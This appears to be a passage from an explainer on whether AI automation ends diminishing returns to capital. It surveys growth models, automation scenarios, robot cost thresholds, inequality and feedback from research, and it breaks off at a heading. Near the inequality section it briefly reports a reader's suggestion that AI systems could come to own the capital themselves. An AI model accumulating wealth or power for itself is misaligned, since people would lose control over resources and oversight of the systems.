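These growth rates are generous because they assume that each unit of capital produces output equal to its own value every year. If it produced a quarter of that, growth in the 99% economy would fall below 2% a year when output reached only about 7. The ceiling would still be 10,000, but the economy would approach it very slowly, and capital would stop growing well short of it.

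In practice b rises over time, and the ceiling rises with it. At σ = 0.5, if the share of tasks that people do shrinks by 1% a year, the ceiling rises by about 2% a year. Aghion and colleagues show that an economy can grow steadily in this way forever, approaching full automation without reaching it.

In their simulation, capital's share of income settles at about a third, even though people end up doing almost none of the tasks. Automation pushes capital's share up, but as capital accumulates, automated goods become cheap and people spend a smaller fraction of their income on them. The economist William Baumol described a similar pattern in 1967, in which the parts of an economy that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. Growth in this model still comes from new technology, as in Solow's, and would eventually stop if automation did.

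### What past automation suggests

People who hold this view favour computers as an example. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who observes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

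Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, add that computers' share of American business income rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. The fall would be expected if computing and other inputs are gross complements. It is weaker evidence about machines that can also do the other tasks.

Jones and Tonetti use the task model to work out how much past growth came from automation. They start from growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output growth not explained by increases in capital and labour. In American private business, TFP grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023.

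In their model, a firm hands a task to machines once machines become as cheap as people. The switch itself therefore saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the pace of machines. TFP growth is then

baseline growth + capital's share of income × (growth of machine productivity − growth of human productivity).

Both productivities apply to given tasks, and baseline growth includes improvements in people and gains from any other source. To separate the two terms, Jones and Tonetti need the automation rate, the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. They also assume that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labour as the average human task.

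With σ = 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% a year is enough to account for all of the 2.3% annual growth in labour-augmenting productivity, because automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks. Baseline growth is then at most −0.1%, so machines must account for essentially all TFP growth. Since capital earned only about 35% of income, machines' productivity must have grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. The gap is at least 3 points in every sector studied.

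They then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. TFP growth would have been 87% lower. This is the best quantitative support for the view, since it implies that improving machines at a fixed set of tasks adds less and less.

The automation rate is the weak point in the argument that machines drove growth. Jones and Tonetti estimated it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By that measure, automation in private business rose from about a third of tasks in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the argument loses most of its support.

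The March 2026 version is marked "Preliminary — the numbers may change", and they have already changed since January, when Jones and Tonetti put the minimum gap across sectors at 5 points.

### How slowly growth might accelerate

Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend, compared with 19% in the January version. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% and reaches 9.6% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

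If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. But in the slower version, the need for people in those tasks makes no visible difference for 75 years, until machines have taken over nearly everything else. So over a lifetime, the speed of automation matters much more than whether some tasks always need people.

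One of their exercises makes the limit look tighter than it is. They suppose that machines take over half of what labour now does, worth a third of GDP, and do it with infinite productivity. With σ = 0.3, their formula gives a rise in GDP of just under a fifth. But the formula holds the output of every other task fixed, which assumes that the people who used to do the automated work produce nothing afterwards.

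If those people moved to the remaining human tasks, they would double the labour there, and output would rise by about 48% under the same production function. If capital then grew until its return was back at its old level, output would be about 2.7 times what it was. Output is still finite, but the weak links limit it far less once workers and capital can move.

### The conditions for double-digit growth

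The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that automation can weaken or remove diminishing returns in theory. They say that a modified Solow model with harmless-looking parameters is enough to produce an explosion of growth. Their objection is that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which they think must hold before growth reaches double digits:

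- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines make.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- Automated research makes technology grow explosively.

Only the first two directly concern whether returns to capital diminish. The second is gross complementarity among the goods people buy. If machine-made goods become very cheap and people spend most of their money on things that machines cannot fully produce, making more of the cheap goods adds little to GDP. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", whose value depends on the people involved.

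The claim that all five assumptions must hold is too strong. In the 99% economy above, output grows by more than 10% a year for decades without any research. But that economy has very productive machines, and with less productive ones it would need something like the fifth assumption to grow that fast.

Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about income levels before growth rates. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. They consider annual growth of 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline than 10% for the next 10 to 15 years. They have bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, so they could still win if growth reached 12% in one year, even though that would contradict their argument.

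### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a task model to compare possible futures up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 and let either capital or labour do each task. They assume that AI can do only cognitive work, which employs about 62% of workers, and that robots do not advance rapidly. These assumptions leave much of the work to people, which is one reason the scenarios stop at 2030. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

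The scenarios differ mainly in how much work AI does, how much it improves that work and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's former tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock, relative to no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
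| Net return to capital (6.5% without AI) | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Average wage, relative to no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy has over 50% more capital than it would without AI, yet the return to capital is higher. This is compatible with diminishing returns, because automation creates new uses for capital faster than people supply more capital. A rising return to capital during an AI boom would therefore not show that diminishing returns had ended.

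These results depend heavily on the supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by about 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price. This response is half of an earlier long-run estimate, but larger than what five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They justify it on the grounds that much of the new capital is computing equipment, which a world market finances and firms can build in a year or two. They also rerun the extreme scenario with other values for this response.

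| Rise in capital for a 1% rise in its rental price | Capital stock | GDP | Average wage | Net return to capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +33.5% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 10.3% |
| 3% | +56.3% | +32.4% | +9.7% | 8.3% |
| 6% | +67.1% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 7.5% |
| Unlimited | +82.2% | +43.3% | +30.1% | 6.5% |

AI has the same abilities in every row, so the differences between rows come from the amount of capital. More capital lowers the return and raises the wage, as constant returns to scale require. Wages fall below their no-AI path only in the first row, where automation has shifted work to capital but capital is scarce.

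Models with weak links can still produce fast growth. Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one with Tonetti, and both use gross complements, but growth reaches 15.4% by 2030 in this paper and 2.5% by 2075 in the other. The main difference is the pace of automation. In the extreme scenario, by 2030 machines take over about 27% of what people did in 2024, whereas Jones and Tonetti's historical rate for private business would give about 10% over the same six years.

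### If machines take over the bottlenecks

Many critics accept that bottlenecks would limit growth but expect machines to remove them sooner. For this reason, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of 30% or more by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones and Tonetti. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) explains the disagreement between the two groups largely by how seriously each takes production bottlenecks.

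Others argue that growth could speed up long before the bottlenecks disappear. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, a simulation with default settings produces growth above 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and above 30% once it has automated roughly 50–70%. Such growth is compatible with a ceiling on output, which limits the level an economy can reach but not how fast it approaches that level. Even the 50% economy in the earlier table briefly grows at over 10%, but such a burst ends unless automation continues.

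Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, replies that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late. The ceiling formula supports both sides. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling rises a hundredfold each time machines take over nine tenths of the remaining human work. Most of the potential gain therefore comes from the last few tasks, which are likely to be the hardest to automate.

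The view's prediction depends on how quickly the human share of tasks shrinks. If the share falls by a constant percentage each year, the ceiling rises at a steady rate. If it falls by a larger percentage each year, growth accelerates. The percentage could also get smaller each year, as it does in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), which models automation that depends on accumulating data. In that model, the human share declines only as a power of time, even when full automation is the eventual outcome.

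For example, if the human share were one divided by the number of years elapsed, the ceiling would rise by about 20% a year in year 10 but only 2% in year 100. Farboodi and colleagues still get explosive growth when capital accumulates too, in a model where data also makes machines better at the tasks they already do.

Some bottlenecks may survive even if machines can do everything. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. A good enough robot would remove the first bottleneck, but not the second if spectators want to watch people. Such preferences are therefore the most durable basis for the view. They keep returns diminishing only if people treat these services as complements to what machines make and keep spending on them as they become relatively expensive. If people would accept the machine-made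 alternative instead, the human share can fall to zero, which would remove the ceiling.

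## The view that returns stop diminishing once machines can do all work

Returns to capital diminish because each new machine shares a fixed number of workers with the machines already there. If machines can do everything the workers do, a new factory can be staffed by robots and produce as much as the last one did. The marginal product of capital then stops falling at some level above zero, and an economy may be able to grow by accumulating capital alone. Few economists dispute the mathematics, but they disagree about whether machines will ever do all the work that matters and, less often, about whether that level would be high enough to sustain growth.

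### Perfect substitution

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models revised in 2025, begin with the simplest case:

Y = AK + BL.

Here A is what a unit of capital produces in a year and B is what a worker produces. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is infinite, and the marginal product of capital, F_K, equals A however much capital there is. This is an AK economy with workers' output added.

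Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With saving rate s and depreciation rate δ, capital grows at

sA − δ + sBL/K.

The last term, the part of growth that comes from people's work, fades as capital accumulates, and growth settles at sA − δ. With the 25% saving and 5% depreciation of the earlier examples, growth continues only if A is above 0.2. If A is 0.4, each machine produces two fifths of its own value every year, and capital eventually grows at 5% a year forever, even if technology never improves. If an invention then doubles A to 0.8, growth rises to 15%. This increase is permanent, whereas a one-off invention in Solow's economy raises growth only for a while.

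Lower saving could offset some of this. But Trammell and Korinek show that if A keeps rising at a steady rate, growth keeps accelerating unless people become far less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

The wage stays at B, but labour's share of income, BL/(AK + BL), goes to zero because only capital income grows.

### When it pays to build robots

Perfect substitution can also emerge in an economy that starts out with ordinary diminishing returns. Trammell and Korinek show how with a model inspired by a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson. Each unit of capital is either equipment, which workers use, or a robot, which does the work of θ people. With a share z of capital in equipment, output is

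Y = A(zK)^α [L + θ(1 − z)K]^(1−α),

where A is now the general level of technology.

Suppose all capital is equipment, so z is one. Another unit of equipment adds αY/K to output. The same unit built as a robot adds θ workers, each of whom adds (1 − α)Y/L. Robots are the better investment once θ(1 − α)Y/L exceeds αY/K, which happens when

K/L > α/[θ(1 − α)].

From then on, owners divide new capital between equipment and robots so that both earn the same return. Equipment and the combined workforce of people and robots then grow in step, which is why returns stop diminishing. Substituting the best division into the production function gives

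Y = Aα^α(1 − α)^(1−α)θ^(1−α)(K + L/θ),

which is linear in capital. Before the switch this economy is Cobb-Douglas with σ = 1, and after it σ is infinite. An estimate of σ made the year before would give no warning.

The threshold can be turned into a price. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. They give labour an exponent of 0.7, so α is 0.3. A robot that does one person's work costs 1/θ, and it is worth building if

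1/θ < (0.7/0.3) × $424,000 ≈ $990,000.

Owners would therefore start building robots once the cost fell to just under a million dollars each. This threshold is high because the robot replaces an average worker completely and lasts as long as other equipment. A robot that wore out sooner or needed expensive upkeep would have to be cheaper. An α of 0.4 would also lower the threshold, to about $640,000.

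The switch can happen even if robots never get cheaper. If ordinary technical progress raises capital per worker by 2% a year, the threshold price rises at the same rate and reaches $2 million in about 35 years. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect the switch to happen eventually if machines that can do all work are possible at some price.

After the switch, adding robots doesn't change wages, but wages fall if robots get cheaper. In the example, halving the price of a robot raises F_K by about 62% and lowers the wage by about 19%, because owners move capital into robots, which leaves each worker with less equipment.

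### How cheap an AI worker has to be

The switch to robots doesn't by itself produce endless growth. When robots first become worth building, the marginal product of capital, F_K, stops falling and stays at the level it has reached. Growth continues indefinitely only if saving out of that return exceeds depreciation.

Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for this in a similar model. Savings pay either for ordinary capital or for AI systems, each of which costs c dollars and does the work of one person. Technology is constant. If depreciation is small, the economy grows by more than 30% a year, which is their definition of explosive growth, when

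c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

The exponent is one divided by labour's 0.7. The same formula gives other growth rates, because growth before depreciation is proportional to s and to c^(−0.7):

growth rate = 0.3s(150,000/c)^0.7 − δ.

The table uses 25% saving and 5% depreciation.

| Cost of an AI system that does one person's work | Long-run growth from accumulation alone |
|---|---|
| $990,000 | none; capital settles at about $660,000 per worker |
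| $500,000 | none; capital settles at about $910,000 per worker |
| $150,000 | 2.5% a year |
| $50,000 | 11% a year |
| $15,000 | 33% a year |

Growth can continue without end only if a robot costs less than about $270,000. Between that and $990,000, firms build robots and returns to capital no longer diminish, but capital still reaches a steady state. People who argue that growth would take off once machines can replace workers tend not to discuss this range.

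Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c at $15,000. They assume that an AI system needs as much computation as a human brain, which they put at 10^15 operations a second, and divide that by the number of operations a second that AI hardware delivers per dollar. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is enough for explosive growth, and Western countries have historically saved about that much. Long delays between investment and results reduce the growth rate only slightly.

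The weakest part of this argument is its estimate of the brain's computing speed. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses a range of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. At the same hardware prices, an AI worker would then cost between $150,000 and $15 million. The growth rate would be at most 2.5%, and at the top of the range nobody would build AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately leave out improvements in hardware, which would lower these costs. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies, which would raise them.

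Falling hardware prices account for most of the growth in Hanson's original paper. Erdil and Besiroglu report that output in his model grows by 4.3% a year before machines take over most jobs, and afterwards at roughly the rate at which computing capacity was improving, 40% a year. Overall, they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, which is more cautious than their formula implies.

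### Constant returns before full automation

Returns can stop diminishing while some tasks still need people. In the task model of the previous section, output was simply K + L when capital was scarce relative to the tasks machines could do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, prove this for any elasticity between tasks above zero. If machines can do a share Φ of tasks, then

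Y = A(K + L) as long as K/L ≤ Φ/(1 − Φ),

with capital measured so that one unit does one worker's work. People then do some of the tasks machines could do, so another machine frees a person for the remaining human tasks and is as useful as another person.

Returns to capital stay constant only if automation keeps ahead of the accumulation of capital. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks unautomated. Wages collapse to the level of the return on capital, but by about year nine the economy has built enough machines to make labor scarce again. After that, returns to capital diminish as before.

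Whether machines can eventually do all work depends on how complex human tasks can be. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computation they require and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially. If task complexity has an upper limit, as it would if brains are finite computers, machines reach it on a definite date and the economy becomes an AK economy permanently. If it has no limit, some tasks are always left for people. In the version of this case they analyse, machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, and the long-run outcome depends on that percentage. The results below use σ = 0.5, A = 0.5 and the other values from their simulations.

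| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth of output | Return to a unit of capital, before depreciation | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year | settles at 0.18 | grows 2% a year |
| 15% | 18% a year | tends to 0.5 | grows 6% a year |
| 20% | 18% a year | 0.5 | stays at 0.5 |

In the first row, capital and labour never become perfect substitutes, and growth depends on the pace of automation, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues. In the second row, people remain scarce enough for wages to rise, but the return to capital still approaches its maximum because the human share of tasks shrinks so quickly. The economy stays in the range where output is A(K + L) only in the third row.

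Two statements in the paper don't fit these results. According to one lemma, the return to capital tends to A whenever the automated share of tasks tends to one. The first row is a counterexample, because the ceiling on output there rises by only 2% a year and capital can't outgrow it for long. Korinek and Suh also say that labour's share tends to one in cases like the second row, but if wages grow by 6% and output by 18%, labour's share must tend to zero.

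The 18% growth rate depends on households choosing to save 56% of output because the return is so high, so it is not a forecast either. If they saved 25%, the same fully automated economy would grow by 2.5% a year.

### Restrepo's replacement for the Inada conditions

Restrepo sorts all the kinds of work in an economy into two groups. Work is a "bottleneck" if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or its marginal product, also grows without limit. It is "supplementary" if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Restrepo suggests that energy, logistics and science may be bottlenecks, and that hospitality, crafts and much of academic economics may be supplementary.

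In Restrepo's model, these conditions lead firms to automate bottleneck work, whereas Inada's conditions bring growth by accumulation to a halt. If only people did some kind of bottleneck work, the amount of it would be limited and its marginal product would keep rising. Eventually that marginal product would exceed what the computing power needed to replicate the work could produce elsewhere, and firms would switch to machines.

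The floor follows from a short argument. Suppose that computing power can do every kind of work at some finite cost, and that firms spread it evenly over all of them. With constant returns, doubling the computing power doubles what it produces, so output can never fall below a fixed multiple of computing power. The marginal product of computing power declines during the transition and then levels off at a positive number A. In the long run,

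Y = A(Q + H) + N,

where Q is computing power, H is the work of people who compete with machines, measured by the computing power it saves, and N is a bounded contribution from people whose supplementary work machines leave alone.

This allows some work to stay human forever without putting a ceiling on growth. Live performance, for example, could stay human indefinitely without harming growth if it is supplementary. But labour can count as a bottleneck even in an economy that can grow forever with a fixed workforce. This happens in the earlier CES economy with σ = 2 and a = 0.5, where labour counts as a bottleneck because the wage rises without limit as capital grows.

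The result depends on the assumption that a finite amount of computing power can replace any kind of work. Restrepo defends this assumption even for therapy, arguing that enough computation can make up for a missing human touch. In his view, few people would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were always available and had the skill of a whole team of experts. The assumption is harder to defend for professional athletes, an example from Jones and Tonetti. If no amount of computing power could replace some essential kind of work, the marginal product of computing power would fall to zero.

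Restrepo also assumes that computing power grows without limit, and output then grows at the same rate. This proves that returns have a floor, but not that an economy can afford to keep growing, because the model leaves out the cost of building computers, which has to come from saved output. Computing power also starts low. Restrepo puts the economy's present capacity at 10^21 operations a second, which equals between 1,000 and 100,000 people by the paper's range for the brain.

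### Machines that make machines

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, show that the crucial industry for growth by accumulation is the one that makes robots, and that machines don't have to replace people everywhere. They assume that robots could do any task at some cost, but allow equipment and work to be poor substitutes in every industry.

In their worked example, the robot industry combines equipment and work with σ = 0.5, and a robot does ν times as much work as a person. With unlimited equipment, each unit of work yields two robots' worth of output, so a robot can produce up to 2ν robots' worth. Robots can therefore more than replace themselves without human help if ν is above one half, but if it is below, firms never automate and growth stops.

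For a CES robot industry with weight a on equipment, the condition is that σ is at least one, or that

ν > (1 − a)^(σ/(1−σ)).

If a is one half, ν must exceed about 0.06 when σ is 0.8, and 0.84 when σ is 0.2. Endless growth is therefore still possible when equipment and work are gross complements, but it requires robots to be better at making robots.

When the condition holds, the return to capital has a floor. In the worked example, the floor is √(2ν) − 1 per period, which is about 41% if robots are as good as people (ν = 1) and 9.5% if ν is 0.6. As in the simpler models, the floor has to exceed the rate at which capital wears out plus the return savers want. If capital wears out at 5% a period and patient savers want 3%, ν has to be above about 0.58.

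Consumption can grow more slowly than capital even when capital reproduces itself. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which capital alone produces more capital, while consumption goods are made from capital and labour combined in a Cobb-Douglas function. If capital has an exponent of one third and grows by 15% a year, consumption grows by 5% a year, and workers receive two thirds of the income from making consumption goods. If capital and labour are instead gross complements in making consumption goods, consumption levels off while capital grows forever.

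So machines that replicate themselves are compatible with the human bottlenecks of the previous section. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, gives an example with mild preferences for human work. A person's well-being is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

so machine-made goods can contribute ten times as much as human services. With one unit of human services per person, labour's share of spending is 9% when there is one unit of machine-made goods. But people get their fill of those goods, and the share rises to 52% at five units and 99% at ten.

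Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero in the long run. Things other than human services may stay scarce, such as natural beaches and newly invented products. People may never have all the lawyers or weapons they want, since what counts is having more than the other side. Human services also take time to enjoy, and people might not give an evening to a human performer, even for free, if machines offered something much better. These arguments are about who receives the income, but most of them also imply that additional capital would stay valuable, which the floor on F_K requires once output is measured by what people will pay for.

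### What it would mean for inequality

If returns to capital stop diminishing, accumulation no longer raises wages. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel conclude that inequality could then grow without limit. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. They add that growth in leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries, whereas better technology would have kept raising the growth rate if labour had not been a bottleneck.

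Once capital can do all the work, returns no longer fall as capital accumulates. Suppose capital earns 20% a year after depreciation. A family that reinvests 90% of its income gets 18% richer each year, and one that reinvests half gets 10% richer. The ratio of their fortunes doubles about every ten years, and nothing in the economy brings it back down.

Income and wealth are already unequal. On the Gini scale, where zero is perfect equality and one means a single person has everything, the United States is at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. Share ownership is probably well over 0.9, and the companies that gain most from AI may be private ones that ordinary savers can't invest in. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide because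 capital can move between countries.

In a January reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) points out that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. To reach 100%, the return on capital must always stay above depreciation plus whatever savers demand for waiting, no matter how much capital there is. Otherwise capital's share might stop at 70% or 80%. This is right, and the economy in the first section that stalled with about 89% of income going to capital is an example.

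Albrecht describes another route to a zero labour share, mistakenly claiming that perfect substitution makes labour worthless however much capital there is. In Y = AK + BL, a worker still earns B, so labour's share falls to zero only if capital keeps growing.

Albrecht's most distinctive objection is that rapid progress makes AI hardware obsolete. If chips lose 30% of their value a year and savers want a 3% return, they have to return 33% a year to be worth buying. Depreciation on that scale does matter, because growth in the $15,000 row of the earlier table would fall from 33% to about 17% if AI systems depreciated by 30% a year and other capital by 5%.

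But chips lose value because newer ones are better value for money, not because they wear out, so a dollar of savings buys more computing power every year. A machine that costs $1, produces 20 cents a year and falls in price by 25% a year doesn't clear a 33% hurdle today, but in two years the same machine costs 56 cents and returns about 36% of its price. The hurdle also drops if the price stops falling. As long as the machine's output holds its value, obsolescence delays investment more than it prevents it.

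The disagreement over the capital tax is largely about timing. Albrecht argues that savers who require a fixed after-tax return will save less if capital is taxed, leaving workers with less capital and lower wages. That holds while capital and labour still complement each other. Once output is AK + BL, the wage no longer depends on the amount of capital, so the tax slows growth instead of lowering wages, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge. They later added that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would avoid slowing growth in an AK economy, although wealth would still become concentrated.

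Other critics question the essay's assumptions about the world more than its economics. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi objects that the essay assumes a stable world in which humanity survives and heirs keep their property. A reader commenting on the essay thought it more likely that AI systems would end up owning the capital themselves, because they would understand new kinds of assets better than people do. Both objections concern who would collect the returns to capital, and neither gives a reason for those returns to diminish.

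## The view that returns increase when machines also do research

The growth rates in the previous section mostly came from accumulating capital while technology stayed the same. But an economy that can build its own workers can probably also build its own researchers, and then more capital would bring better technology as well as more machines. On this view, capital and ideas together can have increasing returns even when capital alone has diminishing ones, so growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish.

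### Why ideas change the returns

Every factory can use the same design at once, whereas a machine can be in only one factory at a time. An economy with constant returns to capital and labour can double its output by doubling both, with the knowledge it already has. If its knowledge also improves, output more than doubles.

Suppose labour is fixed and output is proportional to AK^α, where A is the level of technology, K is capital and α is below one. If α is one third, doubling capital raises output by only 26%. Doubling both capital and the level of technology raises output by 152%, even though returns to capital alone still diminish. But doubling the level of technology may take far more than double the research.

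### The condition for faster-than-exponential growth

Trammell and Korinek make the growth rate of technology proportional to

A^(−β)K^ξ.

Here β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances, and ξ measures how much extra capital speeds up research. If capital stays proportional to output, K is proportional to AK^α, and so to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the formula makes the growth rate of technology proportional to

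A^(ξ/(1−α) − β).

When the exponent is positive, every improvement in technology raises the growth rate, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy could do that, so one of the assumptions must fail first, but growth could accelerate a great deal before then. When the exponent is negative, technology keeps improving but its growth rate falls towards zero. The condition for acceleration is therefore ξ/(1 − α) > β, which is the same as

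α + ξ/β > 1.

In this second form, α is what capital adds directly and ξ/β is what it adds through ideas, and neither has to exceed one by itself.

If machines can fully replace researchers, ξ equals λ, which measures the returns to research effort. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of research, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work.

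The usual estimate of λ/β, about one third, comes from Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. When growth is constant, λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Their paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that American research productivity halves every 13 years, as quoted in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the American think tank FAI. To keep growth constant, the country must therefore double its research effort every 13 years, or raise it by about 5.5% a year.

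Trammell and Korinek also cite a higher estimate, about three fifths, from Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of people went into research. This decline makes ideas look harder to find than they are. AI would avoid this problem because an owner can run many copies of the best model.

| α | Situation | α + λ/β, Bloom and co-authors | α + λ/β, Ekerdt and Wu |
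|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Capital's traditional share of income | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 0.40 | Capital's share somewhat higher | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | Machines do all work, natural resources earn 5% | 1.28 | 1.55 |

With the first estimate, the feedback dies out unless α is above two thirds, so sustaining it requires automating much of production as well as research. With the second, automating research is almost enough on its own at today's capital share. But both results depend on the assumption that production is Cobb-Douglas. If capital and labour are gross complements in production, extra capital eventually adds almost nothing to output directly, and the condition becomes λ > β, which neither estimate meets.

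The sum determines whether growth speeds up, but not how quickly. Bloom and his co-authors can estimate only the ratio of λ to β, so both could be very low or both very high. Suppose the ratio is one third and capital keeps pace with output. When α is 0.95, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 80% if λ is 1, but by only 13% if λ is 0.2. When α is one third, each doubling cuts the growth rate by half if λ is 1 and by 13% if λ is 0.2. So even if the feedback eventually dies out, that could take a very long time.

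Automating research would also boost growth temporarily. With a ratio of one third, a thousandfold rise in research effort eventually makes technology ten times better than it would otherwise have been. Trammell and Korinek assume that a virtual researcher needs 10^15 operations a second. They calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million of them, roughly the number of human researchers, and that this capacity doubles about every ten months. If a researcher instead needs as much computing power as Restrepo estimates for the brain, the same chips could run between 10,000 and a million.

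Even a temporary boost might start a lasting acceleration, because research could hasten the arrival of machines that do all production work. Those machines would raise α and so satisfy the condition. In an AK economy, where α is one, any positive feedback from capital to research makes growth faster than exponential.

### Feedback between kinds of research

Some kinds of research have much better returns than average. Semiconductor efficiency has doubled about every 18 months while the number of researchers has grown only a fifth as fast, which implies a λ/β of about 5. Trammell and Korinek add that λ/β seems to be above one for AI software. The chip figure is probably too high, because any gains from ideas borrowed from other fields are counted as the work of the industry's own researchers.

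A paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Korinek extends the condition to an economy where better hardware and better software both increase the number of virtual researchers. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the 2026 version as a model of spillovers across the economy, with AI as one sector in a larger loop.

A simple example shows why such links matter. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, and the effective number of researchers is proportional to hardware quality times software quality. If all research uses this workforce, progress accelerates when

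λ/β for hardware + λ/β for software > 1.

With 0.6 for each, neither hardware nor software research could sustain acceleration by itself, but together they can, because better chips speed up software research and better software speeds up chip research. If the economy also builds more chips as it grows, and AI does research on everything else, the sum gains a third term: the λ/β of general research divided by 1 − α. This term is about 0.5 with Bloom and his co-authors' estimate and today's capital share, so hardware and software would need to add only about 0.5 for the sum to reach 1.

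The average for all research can therefore be too pessimistic for an economy where the most productive fields contribute to the others. But the example is optimistic in another way, because it assumes that a large advance in software can make up for a small one in hardware. If research needs both in fixed proportions, the slower one limits overall progress. New chip designs also speed up research only after someone has built the chips.

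### How data can have the same effect

Growth can also accelerate without any researchers, if machines improve by learning from what the economy produces. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, each task generates data whenever a person or machine performs it, and the productivity of capital in that task is proportional to D^η, where D is the accumulated data and η is between zero and one. Data has diminishing returns, which can be severe. If η is 0.1, doubling productivity takes about a thousand times as much data.

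Growth slows towards zero if the capital stock is fixed, but if capital can accumulate, output becomes infinite in finite time for any positive η. As data builds up, machines take over nearly every task, so output approaches AK, where A now depends on data. Output then grows at a rate of at least sA − δ, where s is the saving rate and δ is the depreciation rate. More output means more data, which raises A and therefore the growth rate. Even if A is at first too low for machines to replace themselves, people keep producing, and their work raises A by adding data that never wears out.

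The infinite output depends on the AK part of the model. If output were instead D^ηK^α, growth would accelerate only if α + η > 1. η would have to be above two thirds if α were one third, but only above 0.05 if α were 0.95. Diminishing returns to data can therefore matter a lot until machines can do nearly all the work, and very little after that.

The result also requires data to improve machines without limit. Farboodi and colleagues assume that a task's productivity is the inverse of an AI system's error rate, raised to some power, and they call this a substantial assumption. A system that already does a job almost perfectly can learn little from doing it again. If productivity in every task has a maximum, A stops rising and growth settles at a constant rate, as in an ordinary AK economy.

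### What sustained acceleration in AI research requires

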